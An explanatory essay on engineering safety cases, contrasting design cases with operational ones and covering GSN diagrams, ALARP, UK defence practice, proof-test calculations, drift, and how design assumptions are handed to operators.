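# Safety cases in design and in operation, and who is responsible for each

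## What a safety case is and the two claims it must support

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for military aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and offshore platforms, and the practice has spread to health software, automated vehicles and advanced AI. The word "system" covers more than machines. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, the safety engineer Tim Kelly (2003) includes networks of pipes, software configurations and sets of operating procedures among the systems that can have a safety case.

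The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, the UK's military flying regulator, traces Britain's use of safety cases to a change in the law. Before the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, separate rules told each industry which precautions to take, and legislators usually wrote them after an accident. The Act set general goals and left organisations to work out how to meet them. It did not require safety cases, but high-risk industries adopted them to show that they had met the goals, and the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster led to a legal requirement for them offshore. An organisation that runs something dangerous now has to explain why it is safe, rather than just show that it took the precautions on a regulator's list.

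Two organisations usually contribute to the explanation of why a system is safe. The developer designs and builds the system and, before anyone uses it, argues from the specification and the tests that it is safe. This argument is the design safety case. The operator uses the system and controls its daily running, and needs an operational safety case, which covers the system as the operator's own people use, staff and maintain it. The developer's argument depends on assumptions that often only the operator can keep true.

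### The parts of the argument

A factory press, for example, shapes sheet metal by closing two heavy plates on it. The worker starts the press by holding down two buttons, set far enough apart to keep both hands clear of the plates.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. In this example, the hazard is the plates closing while someone's hand is between them. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The operating context is the uses, users, surroundings and limits within which the safety claim applies. It might specify one trained worker, one grade of metal, both buttons working and a monthly brake inspection.

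A claim is an assertion about the system, such as "the press will not close on a worker's hand". Evidence is the factual material that supports it, such as test results, fault analyses and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and people tend to leave it out. Suppose the factory has records of a thousand test runs without an unwanted closure. The records prove little without an argument that the tests covered the ways a worker might start and stop the press, that the tested machine ran the same software as the one on the factory floor, and that its brake was in no better condition than the monthly inspections will maintain. Each of those is a further claim and needs its own evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems under a British defence contract, call a claim that nobody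 justifies an assumption.

Kelly reports from reviewing real safety cases that they often contain hundreds of pages of fault analysis but hardly a word on how it bears on the safety objectives, so the reader has to guess at the argument. He also insists that a safety case state its context, because almost anything is dangerous if used wrongly. He gives the example of a house-brick, whose safety is hard to argue without saying how it will be used.

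### Reading an argument diagram

Long arguments in prose are hard to follow, especially when they often refer to other documents. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents the argument as a diagram with four main kinds of element. Goals are claims, drawn as rectangles. Strategies, drawn as parallelograms, state how a goal will be broken into smaller ones. Context, drawn as a box with rounded ends, states the terms on which a goal applies. Solutions, drawn as circles, each point to an item of evidence. The reader works down the diagram, asking why each goal should be believed, until the answer is a test report or an analysis.

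Kelly works through an example about a press. The top goal is that the logic of the press's control system is free of faults. Two strategies support it: arguing that the control system satisfies all its safety requirements, and arguing that none of the identified software hazards is present. These lead to five smaller goals. One is that after the press has passed its point of no return, only a component failure can cause it to close unintentionally. Two solutions support this goal, a fault tree analysis (which works out the combinations of failures that would cause the accident) and the results of tests aimed at that hazard.

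This layout shows the limits of the argument. The second strategy covers only identified hazards. The goal about unintended closing rules out software faults but not component failure. How often the press closes by accident will therefore depend on how well its owner inspects and replaces the parts, which the top goal does not cover.

Kelly lists the Eurofighter avionics project and London Underground's Jubilee Line extension among the users of GSN. He reports that companies using it argue more productively and agree sooner, though this is based on practitioners' experience, not a measured comparison. Bloomfield and colleagues use a similar notation, Claims Argument Evidence, and add "defeaters", which are recorded reasons for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as the press having closed unprompted last March. An undercutting defeater is a reason to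 distrust the support for the claim, such as all the tests having used a new brake.

### How much risk reduction is enough

No press is perfectly safe, so the case needs a standard for "safe enough". British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The duty holder, whoever the law or the regulator makes responsible for the risk, must show that the risks meet this standard. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2024) explains the test. The duty holder normally starts with recognised good practice, the controls that Britain's workplace safety regulator would expect on a similar system in a similar context. If that does not settle the matter, the duty holder compares the risk that a further control would remove with the money, time and loss of use it would involve. The comparison must favour safety, so the duty holder adds the control unless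 these burdens are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose a light beam that stops the press when a hand crosses it costs £12,000 over the life of the machine and would prevent injuries valued at £10,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour leaving it out, but under ALARP the owner would have to fit it, because the cost is not grossly more than the benefit. If the beam cost £500,000, the owner would have a good case for refusing.

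A risk can be ALARP and still be too high, because a project may apply every practicable control without reducing the risk to a level that wider society would tolerate. The ministry assesses tolerability separately from ALARP.

The ministry also ranks controls from most to least effective: removing the hazard, replacing it with a lesser one, using engineering to keep people away from it, changing how people work, and providing protective equipment. The developer can build in most of the first three. The last two are operational mitigations, which work only if people do something in service, such as carry out a check or follow a procedure. A developer who counts on an operational mitigation is therefore committing someone else to carry it out.

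### The case and the report

The full argument and evidence for a complicated system will not fit in one document, so the people in charge issue a safety case report, which summarises the argument and refers to the evidence. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205*, the regulation that requires safety cases for British military aircraft, the report captures the key components of the case at one point in time. An early report sets out the safety requirements and a plan for meeting them. Later reports support the decision to begin trials, bring the system into service or keep using it after an accident.

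The difference matters because people sign the report. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for the ministry's equipment projects, describes the report as a "snapshot" and notes that nobody can approve the underlying body of evidence as such. A signature from March therefore covers only the press as it was in March. If the factory switches to a cheaper brake pad in June, the report is still signed, but its argument no longer describes the current machine. The guidance warns that a case loses its credibility once it no longer matches the physical state of the system. Kelly says more bluntly that an organisation can own a document called the Safety Case without having a safety case.

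### "Safe to operate" and "operated safely"

Military Aviation Authority rules require a safety case to show that the air system, meaning the aircraft and the ground systems vital to flying it safely, is "safe to operate and being operated safely" within a clearly defined context. The Ministry of Defence applies the same two phrases to all the equipment it acquires. The first claim is about the equipment itself, and the second is about whether people use it by the defined method, within its limits and in the agreed configuration, with the training, supervision and maintenance assumed in the case.

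Either claim can be true while the other is false, and a worker can lose a hand in both situations. Suppose the designers of the press made no mistakes, but a foreman who wants more output tapes down one of the two buttons so that the worker has a hand free to feed in metal. The press is safe to operate, but the factory is not operating it safely. Suppose instead that the workers follow every instruction and the brake is inspected every month, but an error in the control software occasionally closes the plates after the worker has let go. The factory is operating the press safely, in the sense that its people do everything the safety case requires of them, but the press is not safe to operate.

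Good evidence for one claim may therefore be no evidence for the other. For example, a thousand clean test runs are irrelevant to the tape, and a perfect training record is irrelevant to the software.

In the ministry's scheme, the senior responsible owner, the official who runs the acquisition programme, is responsible for delivering a system that is "safe to operate" and for telling the user which risks remain. After that, the user is responsible for ensuring that the system is "operated safely" and, because equipment wears out, for keeping it safe to operate. Responsibility for the first claim therefore passes during the system's life to the user, who did not design it.

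Civil aviation does not use a single, overall safety case. The aircraft manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue for their own part, and the Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood context. Military aircraft do dangerous tasks in widely varying settings, so the Authority wants one argument covering platform, people and environment, with one owner at a time. The Authority is explaining its own rule and offers no comparison of accident rates, but its reasoning is good. Separate arguments fit together only while each party is right about what the others are doing, and a change of context can easily make them wrong.

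### The three-part case in UK defence

British defence structures safety cases for land equipment, such as vehicles, around the two claims. The Defence Land Safety Regulator's *Land System Safety and Environmental Protection Defence Codes of Practice* (2017) divide a safety case into three parts, covering requirements, design, and operation and support. Only the riskier equipment needs all three. A purpose-built vehicle needs them if it could credibly kill one of its crew. An unmodified commercial vehicle with the same worst case can usually have a single document instead, unless the safety committee decides otherwise.

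| Part | What it has to show | Typical evidence | Who usually holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | The safety requirements fit the intended use and setting | User requirements, applicable law, risk targets | The acquisition team, working from needs that the military sponsor sets |
| 2. Design | The design meets those requirements | Hazard analyses, calculations, test and trial results | The acquisition team and its contractors |
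| 3. Operation and support | The remaining risk is ALARP, and the arrangements for safe use are in place and will last | Maintenance and training arrangements, limits on use, emergency plans, incident monitoring | The front-line users, though the acquisition team normally compiles the case |

The parts overlap in time, because work on Part 1 starts when the equipment is only a concept and the team keeps it up for the life of the system. Part 2 has to list the risks that the design leaves for people to control in service, and Part 3 has to show that somebody is controlling them. Separate guidance, ASEMS's *In-Service Safety Management System*, likewise says the case should identify the management arrangements that safety depends on and show that they exist and are effective. Once equipment is in service, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP815 Element 7* (2026) tells users to keep their use of it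 in line with the safety case.

Part 3 is difficult because the evidence that crews are trained and repairs happen on time comes from front-line units, but the Defence Land Safety Regulator expects the acquisition team to develop and maintain the in-service case on the sponsor's behalf. The people who write it therefore mostly don't know whether it is true. Bloomfield and colleagues foresee a further difficulty with autonomous systems, which may have no human operator to carry out the mitigations that Part 3 relies on.

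The regulator has two parties sign Part 3. The acquisition organisation signs that the equipment is safe to operate for the stated use and limits, and that the organisation has described the remaining risks in a way that lets the front line manage them. The capability sponsor, a military office that signs on behalf of the front line, vouches that units will keep to that use and those limits.

The regulator's codes and ASEMS guidance differ on who owns the safety case. The codes make the sponsor and the lead user joint owners of the in-service case. ASEMS guidance has the duty holder sign for the front line, but gives the project's safety delegate ultimate ownership of the whole case throughout the system's life.

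## Why a sound design argument can fail in operation

A design safety case can be free of errors when it is signed and still be wrong about the system in service, because the conditions it assumes can fail in several ways. A check that catches one kind of failure often misses the others.

### A context that does not hold

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) describes an insulin pump whose design case claims that it is safe for "routine use" and defines that use for each type of patient and setting. In a hospital, trained staff operate the pump or supervise its use. At home, a newly diagnosed patient depends on what he remembers from his training until the next check-up, which may be three months away. If he falls into a habit that the definition excludes, every test of the pump remains valid, but the safety claim no longer applies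 to him.

A car crash shows the same problem. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S with "Autopilot" engaged hit a tractor-trailer crossing the highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Tesla had not designed the automation to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and it could not do so. Safety therefore depended on the driver watching the road, and Tesla's first statement stressed that drivers had to stay engaged with their hands on the wheel. The board found that the design let drivers disengage for long periods and use the automation in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

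A design argument that relied on that driver may not have been sound in the first place. A developer who assumes an attentive driver is predicting how people will behave, and that prediction needs evidence like any other claim. Dobbe concludes that the vision system should either detect predictable events such as a crossing truck or operate only where missing one cannot cause a crash. Either remedy would make safety depend less on the driver's attention.

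### Evidence about the type rather than the unit

Developers test prototypes and analyse design standards, but a crew flies one particular aircraft. Fenn and colleagues give the example of collision-avoidance equipment, which the safety case for a British military aircraft must cover. Before delivery, the developer can show that the design standard includes the equipment. This does not show that the factory fitted it to a particular aircraft, that it has worked since, that the squadron has maintained it, or that the crew ran the required checks before flight and after take-off.

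The evidence for those claims comes from manufacturing records, in-service records and the crew's checks. Most of it does not exist when the developer finishes the design case, and the crew's checks are valid for only one flight. Fenn and colleagues observe that design arguments typically do not show this later evidence, so a reader cannot tell that it is missing. The omission matters little for a new fleet built to one standard, but more as individual aircraft accumulate repairs, modifications and faults awaiting repair.

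### Checks that people skip or cannot complete

Design cases often describe operational mitigations in only a few words. Fenn and colleagues object to developers loosely citing "standard operating procedures" as an assumption. An operator who reads that phrase does not learn which procedure matters or how much risk it controls, so he has no reason to keep one check rather than another when time is short. McLeod (2016), in *Issues in assuring human controls in layers-of-defences strategies*, similarly argues that organisations need to be clearer about what they expect of the people who run their plants.

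In March 2018 an automated car being tested by Uber killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on a test driver to take over when the software could not cope, but she was looking at her phone. As Dobbe recounts, the safety board identified the driver's role as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. A mitigation can therefore lapse even when the same organisation develops and operates the system, as Uber did.

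Sometimes people carry out a check but it achieves less than the designers assumed. Chemical plants have protective devices that sit idle for years and can break without anyone noticing, so operators periodically run proof tests to find hidden faults. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, warns that these tests sometimes miss faults, and its *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons. Testing an explosion-suppression canister would destroy it. Staff cannot test some components in the usual way while the plant is running, or without exposing themselves to high pressure or toxic material. Some test methods cannot find every fault. A maintenance log may therefore show every test done on time while the device is less reliable than the design case claims.

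### A worked example: testing every three years instead of every year

Suppose a storage tank has a protective device that closes the inlet valve if the ordinary controls let the level rise too high. The device has a single channel, so one dangerous fault disables it. Hidden faults of this kind occur at a rate, λ, of one per million hours. The developer's case assumes a proof test every year.

The probability that the device has failed is zero just after a successful test, then rises almost linearly to about λT by the next test, T hours later. Engineers call its average over the interval, λT/2, the average probability of failure on demand. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of Norwegian university teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, derives this result. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* takes the same formula from the British edition of IEC 61508, the international standard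 for electronic safety systems.

A year has 8,760 hours, so annual testing gives an average probability of 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. Testing every three years gives 0.013. The standard sorts protective functions into safety integrity levels. Level 2 covers average probabilities from 0.001 up to 0.01, and level 1 covers 0.01 up to 0.1. Testing every three years instead of every year therefore moves the device from level 2 to level 1.

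If the ordinary controls fail once in ten years, the device faces 0.1 demands a year. Multiplying this by the probability that the device fails on demand gives the rate at which the tank overfills.

| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Safety integrity level | Overfills per year | Average time between overfills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0044 | 2 | 0.00044 | About 2,300 years |
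| 2 years | 0.0088 | 2 | 0.00088 | About 1,100 years |
| 3 years | 0.013 | 1 | 0.0013 | About 760 years |

The device is unchanged and every test result in the design case is still true, but the tank overfills three times as often, and the claim that the device meets level 2 is now false. Green (2016), in *Proof Testing*, a consultancy's training slides, states the general rule that a plant that does not test at the prescribed intervals does not get the risk reduction the designers assigned to the device. The level is a crude warning, because extending the test interval from one year to two doubles the risk without changing the level.

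The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The failure rate is constant. A device that wears out with age will do worse than the table suggests.
- Hidden dangerous faults account for nearly all of the time that the device is out of action.
- Each test finds every hidden fault, and the device is as good as new afterwards.
- Repairs take very little time compared with the interval between tests.
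- The probabilities are small enough for the straight-line approximation. In this example the error is under one per cent.
- Demands are rare. HSE limits the formula to devices that face no more than one demand a year, and advises that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much less than one.

The last condition becomes doubtful in this example. The product is 0.1 with annual tests but 0.3 with tests every three years, and at 0.3 there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the tank will need the device between one test and the next. Tests are meant to find a fault before the device is needed in an emergency, and they are much less certain to do so when they are three years apart.

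HSE also gives an example in which some tests find only part of a shutdown valve's faults. The valve has an illustrative failure rate of 0.016 a year, and the plant stops for a full test only every four years. With full tests alone, the valve's average probability of failure on demand is 0.032. If staff also move the valve part of the way every three months, they find the faults that make it stick or stop its solenoid from venting, and the probability falls to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests could not reduce it below 0.014, because they never reveal the remaining faults. A developer who assumed that the quarterly test was a full one would calculate 0.002, about seven times too low.

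### Equipment and staffing that the developer never saw

Makers of protective devices often recommend testing at least once a year, whatever the site. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* contrasts this with IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, which bases the frequency on a calculation for the system "as installed in the operating environment". Two sites with the same device can therefore need to test it at different intervals.

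A sound design argument can fail in operation if repairs take longer than the developer assumed. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a safety valve deep in a subsea well, with a rate of eight hidden failures per million hours and a test every six months. The λT/2 formula gives an average probability of failure on demand of about 0.0175. However, repairs take a month because the operator has to hire a rig. If the well keeps producing during that month, the delay adds another 0.0058, making the true probability a third higher than a developer would calculate by assuming quick repairs.

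Local repair practice can also cancel most of the benefit of a backup. Suppose the tank has two channels like the one above, and either can close the valve alone. With annual tests and quick repairs, the probability that both have failed when needed is only about 0.000026, leaving aside faults that disable both at once. If a repair instead takes a month, and the maintenance crew disconnects both channels throughout while the plant keeps running, this adds about 0.0015 to that probability by Lundteigen and Rausand's calculation, more than fifty times the original figure. Whether a crew can work on one channel and leave the other connected depends on its skill, its instructions and the layout of the equipment on site, and the developer may know none of these.

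A plant's surroundings also affect its risk. In an issue of the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2014) about the Bhopal disaster, David Edwards warns that risk rises when companies build larger plants in places less able to handle the greater hazards. The same accident at two identical plants can have very different consequences if only one has a trained fire service nearby and few people living next to it.

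### Drift under cost pressure

An operator can move from annual to three-yearly proof tests without deciding to triple the risk. Most proof tests find nothing. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with twice the failure rate of the tank's device would be tested annually for about 56 years, on average, before a test found a fault. A manager looking for savings therefore sees a test that interrupts production every year and has never found a problem. The first postponement causes no accident, which makes the second easier to approve.

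The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known account of this process in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He argued against explaining accidents as a series of human errors. He wanted researchers to study the boundaries of acceptable performance, how people adapt to change, and the pressures that shape their behaviour, including fast technological change and aggressive competition. He held that defences are likely to degenerate when the pressure to cut costs dominates. After an accident, investigators often conclude that it had been "waiting for its release".

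The American engineer Nancy Leveson turned this into a principle for designing and managing systems, which Dobbe sets out. Systems tend to migrate towards higher risk, but the migration is predictable. Designers can prevent some of it, and operators can detect the rest by watching for early signs. In the tank example, the number of overdue proof tests would be such a sign, visible years before an overfill. Leveson wants audits to check whether the designers' reasoning still holds in practice, as well as whether staff obey the rules.

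Dobbe notes that operators usually have rational grounds for departing from the written procedure, such as lack of time, financial incentives or first-hand knowledge that the designer did not have. Some of these departures make the system safer. But the designers and operators come to understand the system differently, and the safety case describes only the designers' understanding. *Maintenance of the Safety Case*, a book chapter, estimates that an unused case stays valid for perhaps a year or so before staff turnover, new procedures and many small modifications make it out of date.

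Bhopal is the usual illustration of drift. In December 1984 a pesticide plant there released up to 40 tons of toxic methyl isocyanate gas into the community, and by morning thousands were dead. According to Bloch (2017), a refrigeration unit and alarms that should have prevented the release failed, and none of the equipment for containing a release worked. Chemical Processing's *Bhopal 40 Years Later* reports that the safety systems had degraded over the years or been removed. The plant was also losing money. The petroleum engineering magazine JPT reports that sales were far below forecast and production costs were four times those in the United States. The owners had already decided to close the plant, and it was on its last production run.

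Bhopal fits Rasmussen's account but does not prove it. The financial pressure and the decay of the safety systems are both well documented, but the fact that they occurred together does not show how much of the decay the pressure caused. The original design was also unsound. Chemical Processing traces some of the problems to it and suggests that the company should never have stored the chemical there. Any theory that relies on accident investigations also has a selection problem. Investigators seldom visit companies that faced the same pressure and kept their defences intact, so accident reports cannot show how common drift is, though they do give good reason to check for it.

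### How operational managers judge safety

Everything so far assumes that someone at the plant could notice when a condition of the design case fails. That person is usually the most senior manager on shift. Jan Hayes studied how such managers make decisions at a chemical plant, a nuclear power station and an air navigation service provider. Her book on the research, *Operational Decision-making in High-hazard Organizations*, draws mainly on semi-structured interviews, along with observation at work and a review of documents. She reported the results as stories, with long quotations from the managers.

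Hayes (2012), in *Use of safety barriers in operational safety decision making*, found that when something abnormal happens, these managers look at the state of the safety barriers, the equipment and procedures that stop a hazard from causing harm, rather than work out the risk from first principles. They then set themselves a limit for that situation, a "line in the sand" beyond which they will stop. At the nuclear station, shift managers first complied with the operating instructions and then set their limit, according to the book's chapter *At the Nuclear Power Station*.

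One of them came on duty after staff had found a failed weld inside a reactor that was shut down for maintenance. He asked the technical specialists whether the reactor that was still running could have the same fault, and what the worst credible damage would be. They could not rule out the fault or a significant gas release, so he shut the second reactor down, although no procedure required it. That reactor did have a similar fault, but analysis showed that no gas could have leaked. The station lost a week's generation, and the site manager congratulated him. In Hayes's account, he shut the reactor down because nobody could assure him that a barrier was in place, and he never asked for a probability.

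Hayes studied only three sites and deliberately chose cases in which things went right. Her work shows how experienced managers think, but it cannot show that thinking in barriers leads to fewer accidents than thinking in probabilities. An older study of business managers, *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, is consistent with her account of how managers think. It found that managers were "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability and that their attention to critical performance targets strongly affected their decisions.

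For designers, the finding means that a correct number in a safety case may have no effect on the people who run the plant. In the tank example, the design case gives a probability of failure on demand of 0.0044, provided that someone tests the device every year. A shift manager wants to know whether the device is there and working. If the last test was three years ago and no alarm is showing, he will probably count it as a working barrier, even though the risk has tripled. Thinking in barriers helps him when a barrier is plainly missing or in doubt, as at the nuclear station, but it serves him badly when a barrier weakens gradually, with no visible sign.

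Safety engineers disagree about the remedy. Acfield and Weaver, in a 2012 paper that Fenn and colleagues discuss, conclude that a safety case is the wrong tool for decisions in service. They prefer bow-tie diagrams, which show the barriers that stop a cause from leading to an accident and those that limit the harm if one happens. These diagrams have the advantage of matching how Hayes's managers already think. Fenn and colleagues reply that people who see only the barriers lose sight of how each one contributes to safety and how much confidence in it is needed. They would keep a separate operational case and link it to the design argument at marked "operational claim points".

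The tank example supports Fenn and colleagues on this point, because a plain list of barriers would look the same after three years as after one. But night-shift staff won't work through a fault tree, so the operational case also needs a rule based on the designers' number, such as a ban on filling the tank when the device has missed its annual test.

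## How a design argument hands its conditions to the operator

The developer of the storage tank's protective device knows that safety depends on a yearly test, but the plant decides whether to carry it out. The developer therefore has to pass the condition on, with enough of the reasoning for the plant to see why it matters. In 2024, Fenn and colleagues proposed a mark in the design argument for this purpose, called the operational claim point. They adapted it from the assurance claim point, an older mark with a different purpose.

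### Two kinds of claim point

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) introduced assurance claim points because safety cases were mixing two kinds of reasoning. For the factory press, "the brake stops the plates in time" is about the hazard, while "the testers followed the test procedure" is about whether to trust the evidence. Mixing them makes an argument long and rambling, and its gaps hard to spot. The paper moved the reasons for trust into a separate confidence argument and joined it to the main one at assurance claim points, which appear as small black rectangles on the lines of the diagram.

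A developer can attach an assurance claim point to the link between a claim and its supporting claims, context or evidence. The developer must then justify trusting that link, identify the remaining doubts and show that they are too small to matter. If the evidence is a stress test, for example, the developer argues that this type of test can support the claim and that the testers carried it out faithfully.

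An operational claim point uses the same rectangle with a different label. It marks a part of the design case that somebody must keep true while people use the system. Fenn and colleagues expect to put these points mostly on two kinds of item:

- Context, such as a limit on temperature or pressure. The operator must show how its people will keep the system within the limit throughout its life, usually by following a procedure that they have learned.
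- Evidence that daily operation can change, such as the competence of the staff or the servicing history. The operator must show that this evidence remains good enough, for instance after experienced people leave.

Some items need both an assurance claim point and an operational claim point. The design case for the insulin pump, for example, relies on a list of credible hazards. At the assurance claim point, the developer argues that the list was complete enough when the team finished the design. At the operational claim point, somebody must show that users will notice and report new hazards. Even an excellent hazard study cannot show this, because it ends before the pump enters service.

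Each operational argument has to address the specific condition that the design case leaves to the operator. If that condition concerns how staff use the pump, a hospital cannot show that it is met by citing its good general safety record.

The term "operational safety case" can be confusing here because Kelly used it differently. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes his preliminary, interim and operational cases as stages of one developing argument, with the operational case complete before the system enters service. It may therefore contain no evidence from operation. Fenn and colleagues found that standards and guidance rarely make clear whether the operational case is a later version of the design case or something different. They treat the operational case as a separate case with its own readers.

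### From "routine use" to a patient's check-up

The insulin pump's design case claims safety only for "routine use", a phrase defined in a context box. Fenn and colleagues put an operational claim point on the line between the claim and that box. The point becomes the top claim of an operational argument, which states that actual use will stay "sufficiently close" to the definition throughout the pump's life. They then divide the argument by whether medical staff supervise the patient, because the evidence differs greatly between the two settings.

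| Setting and patient | What the argument must show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, all patients | The hospital's procedures capture routine use, and its staff follow them | Insulin procedures, audit reports |
| Home, child | Training and monitoring are sufficient | Training materials for the parents, records of check-ups every 3 months |
| Home, newly diagnosed | Training and monitoring are sufficient | Training materials for the patient, records of check-ups every 3 months |
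| Home, established patient | Training and monitoring are sufficient | Training materials for the patient, records of check-ups every 12 months |

The hospital needs both of its claims. If its written procedures permit a use that the definition excludes, staff who follow them would still use the pump unsafely. Staff might also ignore correct procedures, which the audits are meant to detect.

The argument for home use is weaker. Training materials show that a course exists, but not that a particular patient took it. An established patient could also depart from routine use for almost a year before anyone checked, and the example contains no argument that a yearly check is often enough. Fenn and colleagues also do not say who should make the argument for home use. The patient runs the pump but will not write a safety case, and the training and check-ups would normally come from his clinic.

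Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through a similar pump example and adds records showing that every user received training. He also gives developers a method for deciding where claim points belong. At each level of the argument, the developer looks for significant ways in which it could be wrong. For each, the developer can rebut the doubt, change the design or the argument, write a confidence argument, ask for an operational argument, or arrange monitoring in service.

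In his example, someone might modify the pump after it leaves the factory. Tests show that the pump is tamper-proof, so the developer rebuts the doubt and hands nothing over to the operator. Hospital staff might also use the pump in a way that nobody planned. No factory test can rule this out, so the developer adds an operational claim point. Experience with earlier pumps reveals that their materials can cause allergic reactions. This hazard was missing from the developer's list, so the developer adds it to the list and the argument.

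Hawkins does not rank these options. The Ministry of Defence ranks engineering controls above procedures, which suggests that a developer should look for a design change before giving the hospital another duty.

He has the developer write the operational argument during development, leaving places for audit reports and training records that will exist only once the pumps are in use. The hospital then knows from the first day which records to keep, much as English hospitals receive a list of the controls that makers of health software transfer to them. But the developer has to describe the practices of hospitals it may never have visited. The British army's acquisition teams have the same difficulty when they write the in-service part of a vehicle's safety case.

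### Evacuation chutes and automatic controls

When someone opens an airliner's door in an emergency, an evacuation chute deploys automatically. After a normal landing, the crew must switch the doors to manual before opening them, or the chute will deploy at the gate. The design therefore depends both on the mechanism working and on the crew remembering to disable it.

Fenn and colleagues support the emergency function with design tests and mark that support with an assurance claim point. The chute's design also requires routine maintenance, so they put an operational claim point on the design as context. The airline addresses this point with a servicing schedule that includes the maintenance, an independent inspection of any work on the chute, and a review of the maintenance logs before each flight.

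Only a procedure supports the claim that crews switch the doors to manual, so a further operational claim point is attached to that evidence. The airline answers that it trains the crew, has them rehearse the procedure in simulated training and has someone check the doors independently on every flight. The cited evidence is a training manual and a training plan, which describe what crews should do. A count of chutes deployed by mistake would be better evidence of what they do.

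Marking these points shows a developer where the design relies on people, so they can consider whether engineering could do the job instead. *Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2025) explores this using the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. When operators dump the particle beam, it is absorbed by a block that must stay at a safe temperature.

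They imagine that operators first control the temperature by waiting a minimum time between experiments, which calls for an operational claim point. Then people who know less about the danger take over, or experienced staff become complacent, and some experiments start too soon. The laboratory responds with an automatic control that measures the block's temperature and prevents an early start. An assurance claim point for the new control replaces the operational one, because no human action remains.

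They remove the condition about the operators too quickly, because the temperature sensor will need maintenance. Automation in this example would replace that condition with one about the maintainers. For the collider's magnets, the same paper puts an operational claim point on the maintenance of an automatic monitoring system.

### Railway conditions and safety case contracts

Railway engineers already had a way to hand conditions over. Railway systems typically consist of many components, according to *ASCE in the rail sector*, a leaflet from the software vendor Adelard. The supplier of a train-detection sensor does not know every line on which railways will install it, so the supplier attaches safety-related application conditions to its safety case. These are things that others must do for the case to hold, such as inspecting the sensor's mounting every six months. The company that builds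 the sensor into a signalling system must either meet each condition or pass it on in its own safety case, until the remaining ones reach the railway that runs the trains.

The current European standard for railway signalling, BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026), distinguishes generic safety cases from specific ones and has a clause on how safety cases depend on each other. The standard is meant to let national railways accept each other's approvals of generic products and applications, but not of any specific application. Under an older form from the CRR, Ireland's rail regulator, a company may write a safety case for a generic product, a generic application or a specific project, but only the project's case can support an authorisation to put the system into service. Approval of a sensor as a generic product therefore does not establish that a particular railway has met the sensor's conditions.

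The standard mostly leaves open who does the work, provided the roles are suitably independent. The CRR wants every chapter of a project's safety case to detail its constraints, dependencies, assumptions and caveats. For some vehicle approvals, it prefers, but does not require, the applicant to work with the company that will run the vehicles.

A list of conditions is easy to pass on, because the railway can follow it without reading the supplier's argument. But the list can leave out the reasons for the conditions. A maintainer who reads "inspect the mounting every six months" cannot tell whether a missed inspection would delay a train or cause a collision. An operational claim point keeps the link between the condition and the hazard. However, Fenn and colleagues have yet to work out how to consolidate many claim points and check them for overlap. Railway practice has the advantage that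 somebody must account for each condition at every handover.

Safety case contracts do a similar job between parts of a large argument. Engineers divide the argument into modules, perhaps one for the pump and another for the hospital. The contract records the claim one module relies on, the claim the other provides, and whether both rest on compatible assumptions. Suppose the pump's module depends on trained staff supervising every patient, but the hospital's module shows this only for weekdays. Anyone who compares the two claims before the pump is put into use will see that weekends are not covered.

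Version 3 of the *GSN Community Standard* (2021), published by the SCSC, a British safety engineering club, developed the notation for modular arguments. Fenn and colleagues suggest that contracts could connect one design case to several operators. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) says it is still an open question how widely industry will adopt modular safety cases.

Engineers are also trying to check some conditions automatically, an approach that suits a temperature limit better than a patient's training. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes software monitors that detect when a running system departs from its design assumptions, but finds that most work on such monitors is not strongly linked to the results of design verification.

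### The argument for bow-ties

In *Integrating Safety Management through the Bowtie Concept*, Acfield and Weaver (2012) prefer bow-tie diagrams mainly because they help integrate an operator's risk assessment, change management and incident investigation. They argue that these activities are most valuable when they fit together. A bow-tie can be used for all of them, within one organisation or across several.

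An airline manager could read a bow-tie diagram for the evacuation chute in a minute. The middle would show "chute deploys at the gate". The left would show the cause, a crew member forgetting to switch the door to manual, followed by the barriers against it, such as training and the independent check. The right would show the possible injuries and the barriers that limit them, such as keeping ground staff clear of the door.

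Bow-ties also make it easy to assign responsibility. In *Control ownership*, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) advises airlines to name the person accountable for each control, and to look for that person well below the chief executive. In *Implementing bowtie into safety management systems*, the CAA recommends linking safety performance indicators to the controls. Neither step requires interpreting a design argument.

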